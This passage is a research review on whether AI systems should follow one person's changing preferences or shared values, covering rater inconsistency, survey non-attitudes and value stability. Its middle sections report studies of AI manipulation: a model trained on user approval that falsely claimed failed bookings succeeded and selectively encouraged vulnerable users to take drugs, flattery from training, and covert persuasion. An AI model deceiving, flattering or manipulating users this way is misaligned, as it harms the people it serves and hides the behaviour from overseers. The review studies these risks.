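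If this is right, repeating the question should help, as the random utility model predicts. A 23 percent rate of changed answers is about what we would expect if everyone gave their usual answer 87 percent of the time. Repetition would not help with non-attitudes, though, because an average score, such as the 53 for the reply to "Hello", still does not show what the rater wants.

Developers can also ask how strong a preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. Their "slightly better" judgements were inconsistent enough that the researchers tested their models only on "much better" ones. This makes the data more consistent but removes the close calls, which are often the cases where a system most needs to ask.

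### Why errors may not average out

Pooling many people's judgements cancels their errors only if errors are equally common in both directions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that judgements of harm don't meet this condition, because the less consistent raters in PluriHarms were also more lenient. Raters' inconsistency correlated with their average harm scores at −0.65, and the more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher than the other half.

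Suppose consistent raters give a request 56 on average, inconsistent raters give it 43, and a developer blocks anything above 50. If half the raters are of each kind, the average will approach 49.5 as the panel grows, so the developer would be more likely to let the request through by mistake with a thousand raters than with ten.

Whether it is a mistake depends on what "inconsistent" means, and Ghafouri and colleagues changed the meaning for this analysis. They grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how widely each person's scores varied within a theme compared with random sets of the same person's scores. This measure does not use repeated ratings. Someone who thinks nearly every request about self-harm is dangerous will look consistent, while someone who gives a low score to a question about prevention and a high score to a request for methods will look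 inconsistent, although she may be judging more carefully.

The researchers also simulated panels of five raters, since developers often have only a few judgements per item. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. In their appendix, however, drawing panels only from the more consistent half of raters changed 17 verdicts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6 percent seems to be the sum of the two counts. Removing the inconsistent raters alone would have changed about 11 percent of verdicts.

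Even that is a lot of verdicts to depend on who was asked, but it doesn't show that the filtered panels were right. A developer who removed the lenient raters might be removing people with a different view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They also found no easy way to screen raters in advance, because age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

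### Could a better error model solve the problem?

A defender of current methods can reply that statisticians already know how to handle unreliable judges. The basic random utility model assumes that everyone makes errors at the same rate, but developers can estimate each rater's error rate, each item's difficulty, and how strict or lenient each rater generally is.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider this the strongest objection to their position, and accept part of it. They agree that if somebody prefers answer A in 75 percent of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. They mainly reply that the four types of response need different treatments. A model that treats every answer as a preference plus noise can't separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which are informative as long as the wording stays the same. They add that standard error models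 are badly suited to errors that lean in one direction.

The second point is weaker than the first, because a separate adjustment for each rater is how one would correct for leniency. The model still couldn't distinguish a lenient rater who is mistaken from one who has different values, but no one could do that from the scores alone.

The first point is about data. A statistical model could treat some answers as coming from a preference and others as coming from none, but telling them apart requires seeing how the same person responds when the question is repeated, reworded or put in a different order. Most collections of feedback contain only one answer per person per item, so a firm preference looks the same as a random click. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that repeating everything would cost too much, and suggest repeating a small share of items. This seems a sensible compromise, and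 an agent that serves one person could likewise repeat its questions about the decisions that matter most to her.

### How well an AI model could know one person

Asking people the same questions twice also provides a standard for judging an AI model of a particular person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the interview project that Earp and colleagues cited. Its simulated people matched the real people's answers 85 percent as well as the real people matched their own answers when asked again.

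The researchers have since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and the revised paper gives the figures separately.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers it got right |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given a two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
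| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing the scores by 79.5 gives context for the original 85 percent. On that scale, the best result with Claude is 92 percent, but always guessing the most common answer, without knowing anything about the person, gets 75 percent.

A model can also predict a person's answers more accurately than she repeats them, so her consistency is not quite the upper limit on its accuracy. If she gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88.4 percent of the time, two of her answers will agree 79.5 percent of the time (0.884² + 0.116²), but a model that always predicted her usual answer would be right 88.4 percent of the time. If instead she always gave the same answer to 59 percent of questions and tossed a coin on the rest, her answers would still agree 79.5 percent of the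 time, and no model could be right more often than that. The true limit for such questions lies somewhere between 79.5 and 88.4 percent.

The models did worse on choices with real money at stake. In five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the interviews and survey answers did not improve the predictions. Every version of the simulation with Claude did about as well as guessing the group's average choice. People's choices had a correlation of 0.90 with their own choices two weeks later, so instability was not the main obstacle.

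Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reach a similar conclusion about surveys. They used data on about 2,000 people who had answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart, and studied how far each person's answers differed from the average. About 61 percent of the variation in these differences was stable, and the other 39 percent was noise. Predictions from a language model given a detailed profile of each person accounted for only 5 percent of the variation. So most of what the model missed was something stable about the person.

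This seems to conflict with the good results from interviews because the two studies asked about different things. The survey that Park and colleagues used is largely about politics, religion, family and work, which a two-hour conversation about someone's life is likely to cover. Ahn and colleagues' model also did much better on questions about which policies people supported than on the rest. A profile seems to help when it touches on the subject of the question, but it reveals little about a preference with no obvious connection to anything else, such as liking jazz or disliking coriander.

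A system that relied on shared values by serving the average answer would ignore every difference between one person and the rest, yet 61 percent of the variation in those differences lasted at least a month. The averages may well be steadier than any individual's answers, but they leave out much of what an individual consistently wants.

The best guide to these differences was a person's earlier answer to the same question. It recovered 58 percent of the stable variation specific to that question, compared with about 10 percent for the language model. Dana's agent would therefore usually do better to ask her than to build an elaborate profile and guess. For a decision she has never faced, it would have no earlier answer to use, so it would have to rely on the profile or ask her a question she may not yet have an answer to.

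## An assistant that can change what its user wants

If Dana has no answer to a question, talking to her agent may help her form one. But if the agent shows her flats in Norway all spring, as in the earlier retirement example, it may serve a wish to live in Oslo that it created.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically. Their model builds on the *Markov decision process*, a standard description of an AI system's task. At each step, the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a score, and the world moves to a new state. The system's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total score over a number of steps H, the *horizon*. In the standard process, the scores come from a single reward function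 that never changes.

Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change, and let the system's actions change it. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of possible states of the world, such as which flats are for sale.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. Each one, written θ, includes anything that affects her judgements, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods.
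- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to state θ′, if they are now in s and θ and the system takes action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person gives to a step when she is in state θ.

The total score is U = Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over the steps from t = 0 to H − 1. An ordinary decision process has only one θ. Here the same step can have several scores, so designers have to choose which θ to use at each step.

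### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the material makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or keeps him one. Leaving him alone returns him to his ordinary views. His scores depend on which views he holds:

| | Score for leaving him alone | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his ordinary views | 10 | −100 |
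| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the designers score each step by what Bob thinks at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this the *real-time* objective. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to it, since a click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. Bob starts with his ordinary views, so the totals are:

| Steps counted | Always leave him alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
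|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

Over H steps, leaving Bob alone scores 10H, and converting him scores −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200. Conversion scores higher when H is greater than 200/90, or about 2.2, so it takes at least three steps. By Bob's original standards, converting him scores −300 over those three steps.

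A larger penalty would only delay this. If Bob's ordinary self scored conspiracy theories at −1,000 instead of −100, converting him would still give the higher total from the thirteenth step on. He could keep raising the penalty as the horizon grew, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the converted Bob could raise his own scores in reply. Adding the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which is as doubtful here as it was for Aneri's present and later selves.

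Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can change from one version to another but not back. If the average score per step after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, causing the change gives a higher total score over a long enough horizon.

A shorter horizon would protect Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait. Clickbait gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations, so it is a good strategy only for a system that ignores later steps. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

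### The reluctant poet

Designers could instead score every step by the person's original wishes. Bob would then be safe, because his ordinary self would judge everything. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how this can go wrong. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and he will hate living as a poet once he becomes one.

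Under this *initial* objective, the best policy is to make Derek a poet and keep him one, because the ambitious Derek, whose scores the objective uses, values that life most. Once he is a poet, Derek scores each step at −10, or −1,000 over a hundred steps. The total leaves these scores out, so the best policy would be the same even if he scored each step at −10,000.

The example also undermines the main reason for using a person's first wishes. If later opinions don't count, a system should have nothing to gain from changing the person. Derek's assistant changes him anyway, because living the life he first wanted turns him against that life.

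### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table gives the reason for using each one and a way it can fail.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Reason for using it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step (θₜ) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Converts Bob if at least three steps count |
| Final | The person at the end (θ_H) | People often judge better in hindsight | Converts Bob even if only one step counts, because the converted Bob does the judging |
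| Initial | The person at the start (θ₀) | Later changes to the person don't affect the judge | Makes Derek a poet, and keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Natural-shift | The person as she would have become by each step without the system | Allows for growth that the system did not cause | Makes Derek a poet, since he would have stayed ambitious if left alone |
| Constrained | The person at each step, but only policies that leave her development unchanged are allowed | Rules out influence altogether | Rules out teaching and therapy too, and often leaves only inaction |
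| Myopic | The person now, for the next step only | The system cannot gain from later changes in her | Still favours clickbait, and handles long tasks badly |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Works well if that version judges well | Somebody has to choose the version, and serving it can still change the person, as with Derek |
| Unambiguous benefit (ParetoUD) | Every version of the person that could arise | No version is worse off than without the system | One version's objection can rule out everything except inaction |

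Under the last objective, the system considers only policies that score at least as well as doing nothing by the standards of every version of the person. From these, it chooses one that cannot be improved for any version without making another worse off.

Carroll and colleagues say that RLHF is closest to the final objective because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore raise its score by winning raters over, whether by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts. RLHF also resembles the myopic objective when each answer is scored separately.

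Another option would be to take a weighted average of the preferences of the person's different selves, as Pettigrew proposes. This would take both Dereks' preferences into account, but somebody would still have to choose the weights.

### Why cautious objectives can mean doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by the standards of every version of the person that could arise. Bob's case is ambiguous because his ordinary self wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, while his converted self wants it to always show them.

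Each time the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory instead of leaving him alone, his ordinary self's total falls by 110 and his converted self's total rises by 200. Any policy that ever shows him one is therefore worse than inaction for his ordinary self, so the unambiguous-benefit objective allows only inaction. That is a good result for Bob, but the same objective would also let his ordinary self block a change that did him good.

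Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores them at 100 and −100. Bob's scores are the same, and so is the rest of his model. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want anyone to convert Bob, and an objective that uses only these numbers has to treat the two cases the same way.

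The model leaves out relevant facts, such as that exercise is healthy and that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues argue that designers can add such facts to a simple example, but will find it very hard to list them all for a system that may influence someone's hobbies, travel plans and politics.

They don't conclude that good assistants are impossible. People have no agreed theory of how to help someone whose wishes are changing, yet they generally help one another acceptably. Societies also hold elections even though mathematicians have proved that no voting rule meets every reasonable demand. These examples are a good answer to anyone who wants a perfect objective before building anything, but they are less reassuring about systems trained to maximise a score. A friend who encourages Diana to exercise usually cares how she is doing, and hasn't practised on thousands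 of other people to learn which words win their approval.

### Manipulation learned from approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on approval produces this kind of influence. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model, on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by other language models.

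In one task, a user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad feedback when the model told them this, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of it with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims, but the model learned to discourage bookings instead. It got approval by making the user want less, like the assistant that makes its user easier to please.

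In another task, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to act on the urge. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would have missed the problem.

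The experiments show that training can produce such tactics when they earn approval, but not how often real users would reward them. The researchers wrote gullibility into the descriptions of the vulnerable users, and they acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour, so the experiments did not confirm that longer horizons make influence worse.

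Newer evidence suggests that flattery has other sources too. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. The models learned from example answers selected by developers before they learned from comparisons of better and worse answers. After learning from the examples, each model already had at least 92 percent of its post-comparison flattery score on each of three tests. The comparisons raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

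This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which the model kept receiving new feedback on its own answers and could learn what worked on particular users. But it means a developer who stopped training on approval could still end up with a flattering model. A user who hears that all her plans are excellent may become more attached to them, whatever caused the model to flatter her.

### How far a conversation can move someone

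Researchers have instructed AI systems to change real people's opinions and measured the effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. AI systems shifted the ratings by about 13 points towards the side they were assigned to argue, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters and 4.7 for ordinary people. In a separate test, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 7.

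The AI systems seem to have won by giving people more information. They made about 37 checkable claims, true or false, per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against the AI. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

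Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues questioned again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

An assistant could also influence its user gradually, without the user noticing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

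Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote about a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate could be due to chance, although the finer scale showed a slight effect.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue, mentioning basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw the subject come up. But this explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect on users who did encounter its arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark probably persuades much less than a whole conversation. Users also became slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

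These results make slow, hidden persuasion look less dangerous than many people feared, at least when a chatbot is simply instructed to persuade. Velez and colleagues did not train their chatbot to be persuasive, and they told it to avoid arousing suspicion. Participants also knew they were in a study.

A personal agent would have many more chances to change what its user wants. Few people ask a chatbot about basic income, but Dana asks her agent for advice about her retirement, so their conversations would be closer to the open one. The agent may also act on her answer straight away. If a conversation makes her favour Oslo for a month, the agent could sell her house before the effect fades.

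It is less clear how much an agent would gain from knowing Dana well. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one research team that found messages tailored to a person's psychology significantly more persuasive and another that found only small effects. Personalisation can also affect people in other ways. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Those whose models used earlier conversations or a questionnaire about them came to differ from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information.

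### Limits on how a person may change

If an assistant cannot avoid influencing its user, designers could try to limit the influence instead of eliminating it. Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose this in *Constructive Alignment*. They criticise the unambiguous-benefit objective because it would often recommend inaction. Under their proposal, a system would try to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five limits:

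- *Inner coherence*: the system should not create lasting conflict between her short-term wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: when she looks back at the end, she should not wish that things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence*: the system may move her preferences only so far, and only so fast, from where they would otherwise have gone.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the system should not add to the factual errors on which her preferences rest.
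- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement would protect Derek, who comes to hate his life as a poet, but not Bob, who ends up approving of his conversion. Epistemic integrity would protect Bob, because the conspiracy theories give him false beliefs, and would allow the trainer to nudge Diana. By treating beliefs separately from preferences, Kanwal and Tran can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which look identical in the earlier model.

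Dana's agent can change her mind about Oslo without telling her anything false, so bounded influence matters a great deal in her case. To apply it, designers estimate the distance Δ(t) between her preferences at step t and what they would have been under a baseline policy. This distance may never exceed a limit δ, and its sum over time may not exceed a budget B. Suppose 0 means that Dana is set on Lisbon and 1 means that she is set on Oslo. She would have stayed at 0.3 under the baseline, but with the agent she moves to 0.4, 0.5 and then 0.6. The distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6. If δ is 0.25, the agent breaks the limit at the third step. If δ is 0.4 and B is 1, it stays within both.

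Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits how far Dana can get from the baseline. She could reach that limit in a day or over a year.

The proposal does not specify δ, B or the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They also acknowledge that comparing with no intervention is a poor standard for someone whose preferences are already shaped by addiction or discrimination, because helping her may require a large change.

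Dana could set these standards herself, as patients with bipolar disorder do when they write instructions for a future episode. But her choice would reflect her views that day, which the agent might already have influenced. The developer could set them, but it may profit from what she comes to want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for serving individuals but warns that systems that do so could gradually shift users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions, which it calls "preference laundering". A public authority would have less to gain from selling Dana a flat, but the agent would then follow standards she did not set.

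In a reasonable compromise, a public authority would ban deception and Dana could choose stricter limits. Her agent would then no longer have a purely single-principal target, because other people would have decided part of how it may treat her.

### Influence on a whole population

Serving shared values would reduce one of these dangers. If the pooled judgement of a million people, rather than his alone, decided what the system shows Bob, the system would gain almost nothing by changing his mind, because his would be only one judgement in a million.

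But a system that talks to everyone can change the shared standard too. Carroll and colleagues note that their model could cover a group by replacing one person's changing reward function with the group's. If the group's scores were the same as Bob's, converting the whole population would produce a net gain from the third step. Pooling people's preferences wouldn't correct this, because they would all be shifting in the same direction.

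*Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the posts they saw altered the emotions they expressed. Velez and colleagues write that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the companies that control the most persuasive systems could gain influence by deciding which positions those systems will argue for.

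Influence on a population is probably easier to detect than influence on one person. Outside auditors can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and check whether its answers begin to lean one way, as Velez and colleagues suggest. An agent that has adapted to Dana through years of private conversations may treat no one else the same way, so auditors would have little to compare.

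## Voters whose answers shift while the poll totals hold steady

An auditor who watches a whole population mostly sees totals, such as the share of people who favour a policy. A total can stay the same for years while many of the people counted in it change their answers. People who think shared values would be a steadier alignment target than one person's wishes can cite this pattern as evidence.

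The political scientist Philip Converse described the best-known case in 1964. Interviewers asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The questions covered foreign aid, school desegregation, and whether the government should leave "things like electric power and housing" to private business. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side as they had two years earlier; coin tosses would have produced 10. The share of the public on each side hardly moved, even though the correlations between answers two years apart were only 0.3 to 0.5 (Smith 1981, *Nonattitudes*).

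A person's 1956 answer predicted her 1960 answer about as well as her 1958 answer did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, answers four years apart should have differed more than answers two years apart. Converse therefore proposed that on each issue, some people had a fixed opinion and the rest had none and answered at random.

Suppose that out of every 100 people, 20 firmly favour a policy, 10 firmly oppose it, and 70 answer by tossing a coin. In each survey, about 20 + 35 = 55 will say they are in favour. About half of the 70 will switch sides between surveys, so about 65 of the 100 will give the same answer twice, the same 13 in 20 that Converse reported. The total stays near 55 even though most people have no opinion.

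Converse tested his idea on the question about power and housing. If he was right, everyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so their 1958 answers should not have correlated with their 1960 answers. The correlation was 0.004. Those who had not switched would be a mixture of people with stable opinions and people answering at random. He predicted a correlation of 0.47 for them, and the result was 0.49. The other questions fitted less well, and Converse allowed for a small third group who had really changed their minds.

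### Missing opinions or bad questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the same interviews and attributed the inconsistent answers to vague questions. Someone who wants private power companies and public housing has no good answer to a question that combines the two, and might reasonably answer it differently each time. When Achen allowed for this vagueness, nearly all of the inconsistency disappeared. He also found that different kinds of people had about equal trouble with the questions, although Converse's theory implies that uninformed people should have had much more.

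Converse had anticipated the complaint about question wording. He had picked out people who raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview, and their answers about that issue were much steadier, almost as steady as party loyalty. Everyone was asked the same questions, so the wording can't fully explain why other people's answers shifted.

Other evidence also suggests that surveys contain many non-attitudes. Smith cites experiments in which offering an explicit "don't know" option typically raised the share who chose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In one Gallup poll, 96 percent of Americans had an opinion on how important a balanced budget was, but 25 percent did not know whether the budget was balanced. Still, Smith thinks both sides made their distinctions too sharp, since a person can also have a weak or confused opinion, or form a sincere one on the spot. Zaller and Feldman (1992)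 later developed this middle position, arguing that most people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind, which makes many survey answers constructed preferences.

Neither Converse nor Achen lends much support to the argument for shared values. If Achen is right, individual voters have fairly steady opinions that better questions would reveal, so there is less reason to give up on using one person's preferences to guide an AI system. If Converse is right, many of the answers behind the steady total are effectively random, and only a minority of the public has a view on the issue for an AI system to follow.

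### What averaging can remove

Pooling answers does remove one kind of error. Suppose that each person's answer on a scale from 0 to 100 differs from the correct figure by an independent error with a standard deviation of s. The variance of one error is s². When errors are independent, their variances add, so the sum of n errors has a variance of ns². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The average therefore has an error of

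s / √n.

A poll can be precise even if every person in it is unreliable, because averaging reduces the error. If s is 20 points, the average of 100 answers has an error of 20/10 = 2 points, and the average of 10,000 has an error of 0.2 points.

Now suppose that the question also pushes everybody's answer up by 8 points. The average keeps the whole 8 points, however many people answer.

| People asked | Error from chance alone | Typical error with a shared bias of 8 |
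|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 8.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 8.0 |

(The last column is the square root of s²/n + 8².) Asking more people makes the wrong figure steadier and more convincing.

Wording is one source of shared bias. In March 2026, the polling newsletter Strength In Numbers put differently worded questions on immigration, spending and transgender rights to 1,035 American adults, and the wording moved answers by up to 60 points. That figure probably exaggerates the effect of wording alone, because one question asked about "an amnesty program" and another about a path to citizenship, which some people may regard as different policies. But rewording the disease problem switched the majority of students from one programme to the other without changing any outcomes, and asking more students would not have shown which majority to believe. The academics who overestimated the effect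 of tenure also shared an error, as did the less consistent chatbot raters who leaned towards leniency.

With yes-or-no questions, even independent errors don't cancel. In the example of 100 people, 67 percent of those with an opinion favour the policy, but the poll total is 55 percent. Coin tosses move every total towards 50 percent, equally in every survey. Althaus (2003), in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, shows that random errors can shift averages on other scales too.

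### Steady public opinion and uneven knowledge

The best evidence that public opinion is steady comes from a much larger collection of polls. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, examined 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked at least twice between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58 percent of them, opinion never moved by as much as 6 percentage points, roughly the smallest change they could distinguish from sampling error. Of the 556 significant changes they found, 44 percent were smaller than 10 points, and 13 percent were 20 points or more. Changes of that size usually took many years. Opinion moved significantly back and forth within a few years on only 31 of 173 questions that pollsters had asked often.

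*The Rational Public?*, a Canadian test covering 1941 to 2001, found public opinion in Canada about as stable as in the United States. It also found that the Canadian government acted ahead of public opinion more often than the American government did. When a government acts first, people may partly be getting used to what it has already done.

Page and Shapiro think that more than coin tossing keeps the totals steady. Coin tosses would split answers evenly on every question, but opinion is lopsided on some issues and divided on others. They found that nearly all the significant changes followed wars, recessions, social trends or new information. In their 1992 book, *The Rational Public*, they conclude that collective opinion reflects a stable system of values shared by most Americans.

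This is a good reply to the suggestion that public opinion is only noise. But it doesn't rule out a shared bias, and Page and Shapiro themselves warn that officials and news media sometimes mislead the public. A steady total also doesn't always indicate a shared value. If 55 percent of people favour a policy for thirty years, the population has remained divided over it.

Another problem, according to Althaus, is that some kinds of people know much more about politics than others. In a 1992 survey with 18 factual questions, the best-informed quarter of respondents averaged 15.6 correct answers and the worst-informed quarter 2.5. Errors from ignorance can cancel out only if they fall evenly on both sides of an issue, and Althaus argues that they often don't.

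Suppose a town has 500 homeowners and 500 renters. Eighty percent of the homeowners oppose a new housing law, and 80 percent of the renters favour it, so the town is evenly divided. But half of the renters on each side have heard too little about the law and tell pollsters "don't know". The poll results then include 100 homeowners and 200 renters in favour, and 400 homeowners and 50 renters against. Measured support is 300 out of 750, or 40 percent. If renters remain less informed, it will be 40 percent every year.

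People who know little may also all give the same answer, for example because they rely on the same familiar slogan. To estimate the combined effect, Althaus used statistical models to predict how each respondent would have answered if they had known as much as the best-informed people but had the same age, income and other characteristics. On some questions, the predicted majority took the opposite side from the actual majority. The method assumes that knowledge changes opinions, but informed people may differ from uninformed people in other ways that the surveys didn't measure. Even so, the predictions are a reason not to treat a steady poll result as what the whole population wants.

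### Broad values in one person

Supporters of shared values usually mean something broader than opinions about housing policy. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* explains that psychologists define values as general goals that guide people across many situations. The most widely used list, by Shalom Schwartz, has ten values, including benevolence, security, achievement and power. Researchers can measure these repeatedly in the same person, so they can check whether broad values are steady without pooling people's answers.

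*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* reports on Dutch adults who answered such questions seven times between 2008 and 2020. For each value, the researchers checked whether the people who gave it the highest priority in one survey still did so in the next. The average correlation between neighbouring surveys, which were one to three years apart, was about 0.53, and over the full twelve years it was 0.44.

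The twelve-year correlation is surprisingly high. If the correlations between neighbouring surveys were below 1 only because people's values really changed, the correlation between the 2008 and 2020 answers should be about 0.02, the product of the six correlations in between. Most of the instability from one survey to the next therefore looks like measurement error.

A rough calculation separates real change from survey error. Answers given about two years apart had a correlation of 0.53, and answers given twelve years apart had a correlation of 0.44, so the ten extra years multiplied the correlation by 0.44/0.53, or 0.83. At that rate, people's true values twelve years apart would have a correlation of about 0.8. This assumes that every survey had the same amount of error and that values drifted at a constant rate.

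But the same reasoning makes Converse's voters look perfectly steady, because their answers were as similar after four years as after two. That is close to Achen's conclusion. Converse saw that a mix of people with firm opinions and people answering at random would produce the same numbers. Some of the Dutch participants may likewise have had settled values while others answered without much thought.

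Stability also varies with age. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* followed Germans who were about 21 in 1990. For conservation values, such as security and tradition, the correlation between successive surveys rose from 0.46 at the start to 0.72 when the participants were in their forties. An AI agent that learned a person's values at 21 would have more reason to ask again than one that learned them at 45.

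Researchers can measure someone's attitude to risk with general questions about how willing she is to take risks or how often she does risky things, or with particular choices between lotteries. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 such measures from 579,114 people. Answers to the general questions were more stable over time than choices between lotteries, although the difference varied with people's ages and the type of risk.

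The measures also agreed poorly with one another. A woman who calls herself cautious every year may therefore be giving a consistent answer that is little help in predicting which lottery she would choose. She might be recalling how she sees herself, or thinking of physical risks such as motorcycles rather than money. Similarly, the qualities that chatbot users said they valued were a poor guide to which answers they rated highly.

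### Many people or more general questions

Comparing a society's broad values with one person's particular choices changes two things at once, so it helps to separate them.

| | Particular policy or choice | Broad value |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 13 in 20 Americans on the same side two years later | Correlation of about 0.53 between neighbouring Dutch surveys |
| Whole population | Opinion moved less than 6 points on 58 percent of repeated questions | Similar average ranking of values in dozens of countries |

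The last entry comes from Schwartz and Anat Bardi (2001), who found that in most countries people on average put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. The entries use different measures, so we can't tell from them exactly how much each change contributes.

An individual's broad values seem to be little more stable than their views on policies. The Dutch correlation of 0.53 is only slightly above Converse's range of 0.3 to 0.5, and Converse used a type of correlation that tends to give lower figures. His voters' loyalty to their party was steadier than either, with a correlation above 0.7. Parties are specific, but they are familiar and people feel strongly about them, which may matter more for stability than how general a question is.

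Pooling people clearly helps, since the policies that Page and Shapiro examined were often quite specific. Part of this advantage comes from averaging, which also works on many answers from one person. Suppose that any two questions about a topic have a correlation of 0.4 because each contains a lot of independent error. If the agent averages ten of them, that average will have a correlation with the average of ten similar questions of

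(10 × 0.4) / (1 + 9 × 0.4) = 0.87.

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder (2008) found that when they combined many American survey questions about a broad issue, people's positions became much more stable over time, in some cases almost as stable as party loyalty. So an AI agent that serves one person can get answers with much of the steadiness of a crowd's by asking her ten questions about money instead of one. It would learn her general attitude to money, but not whether she wants to sell a particular house.

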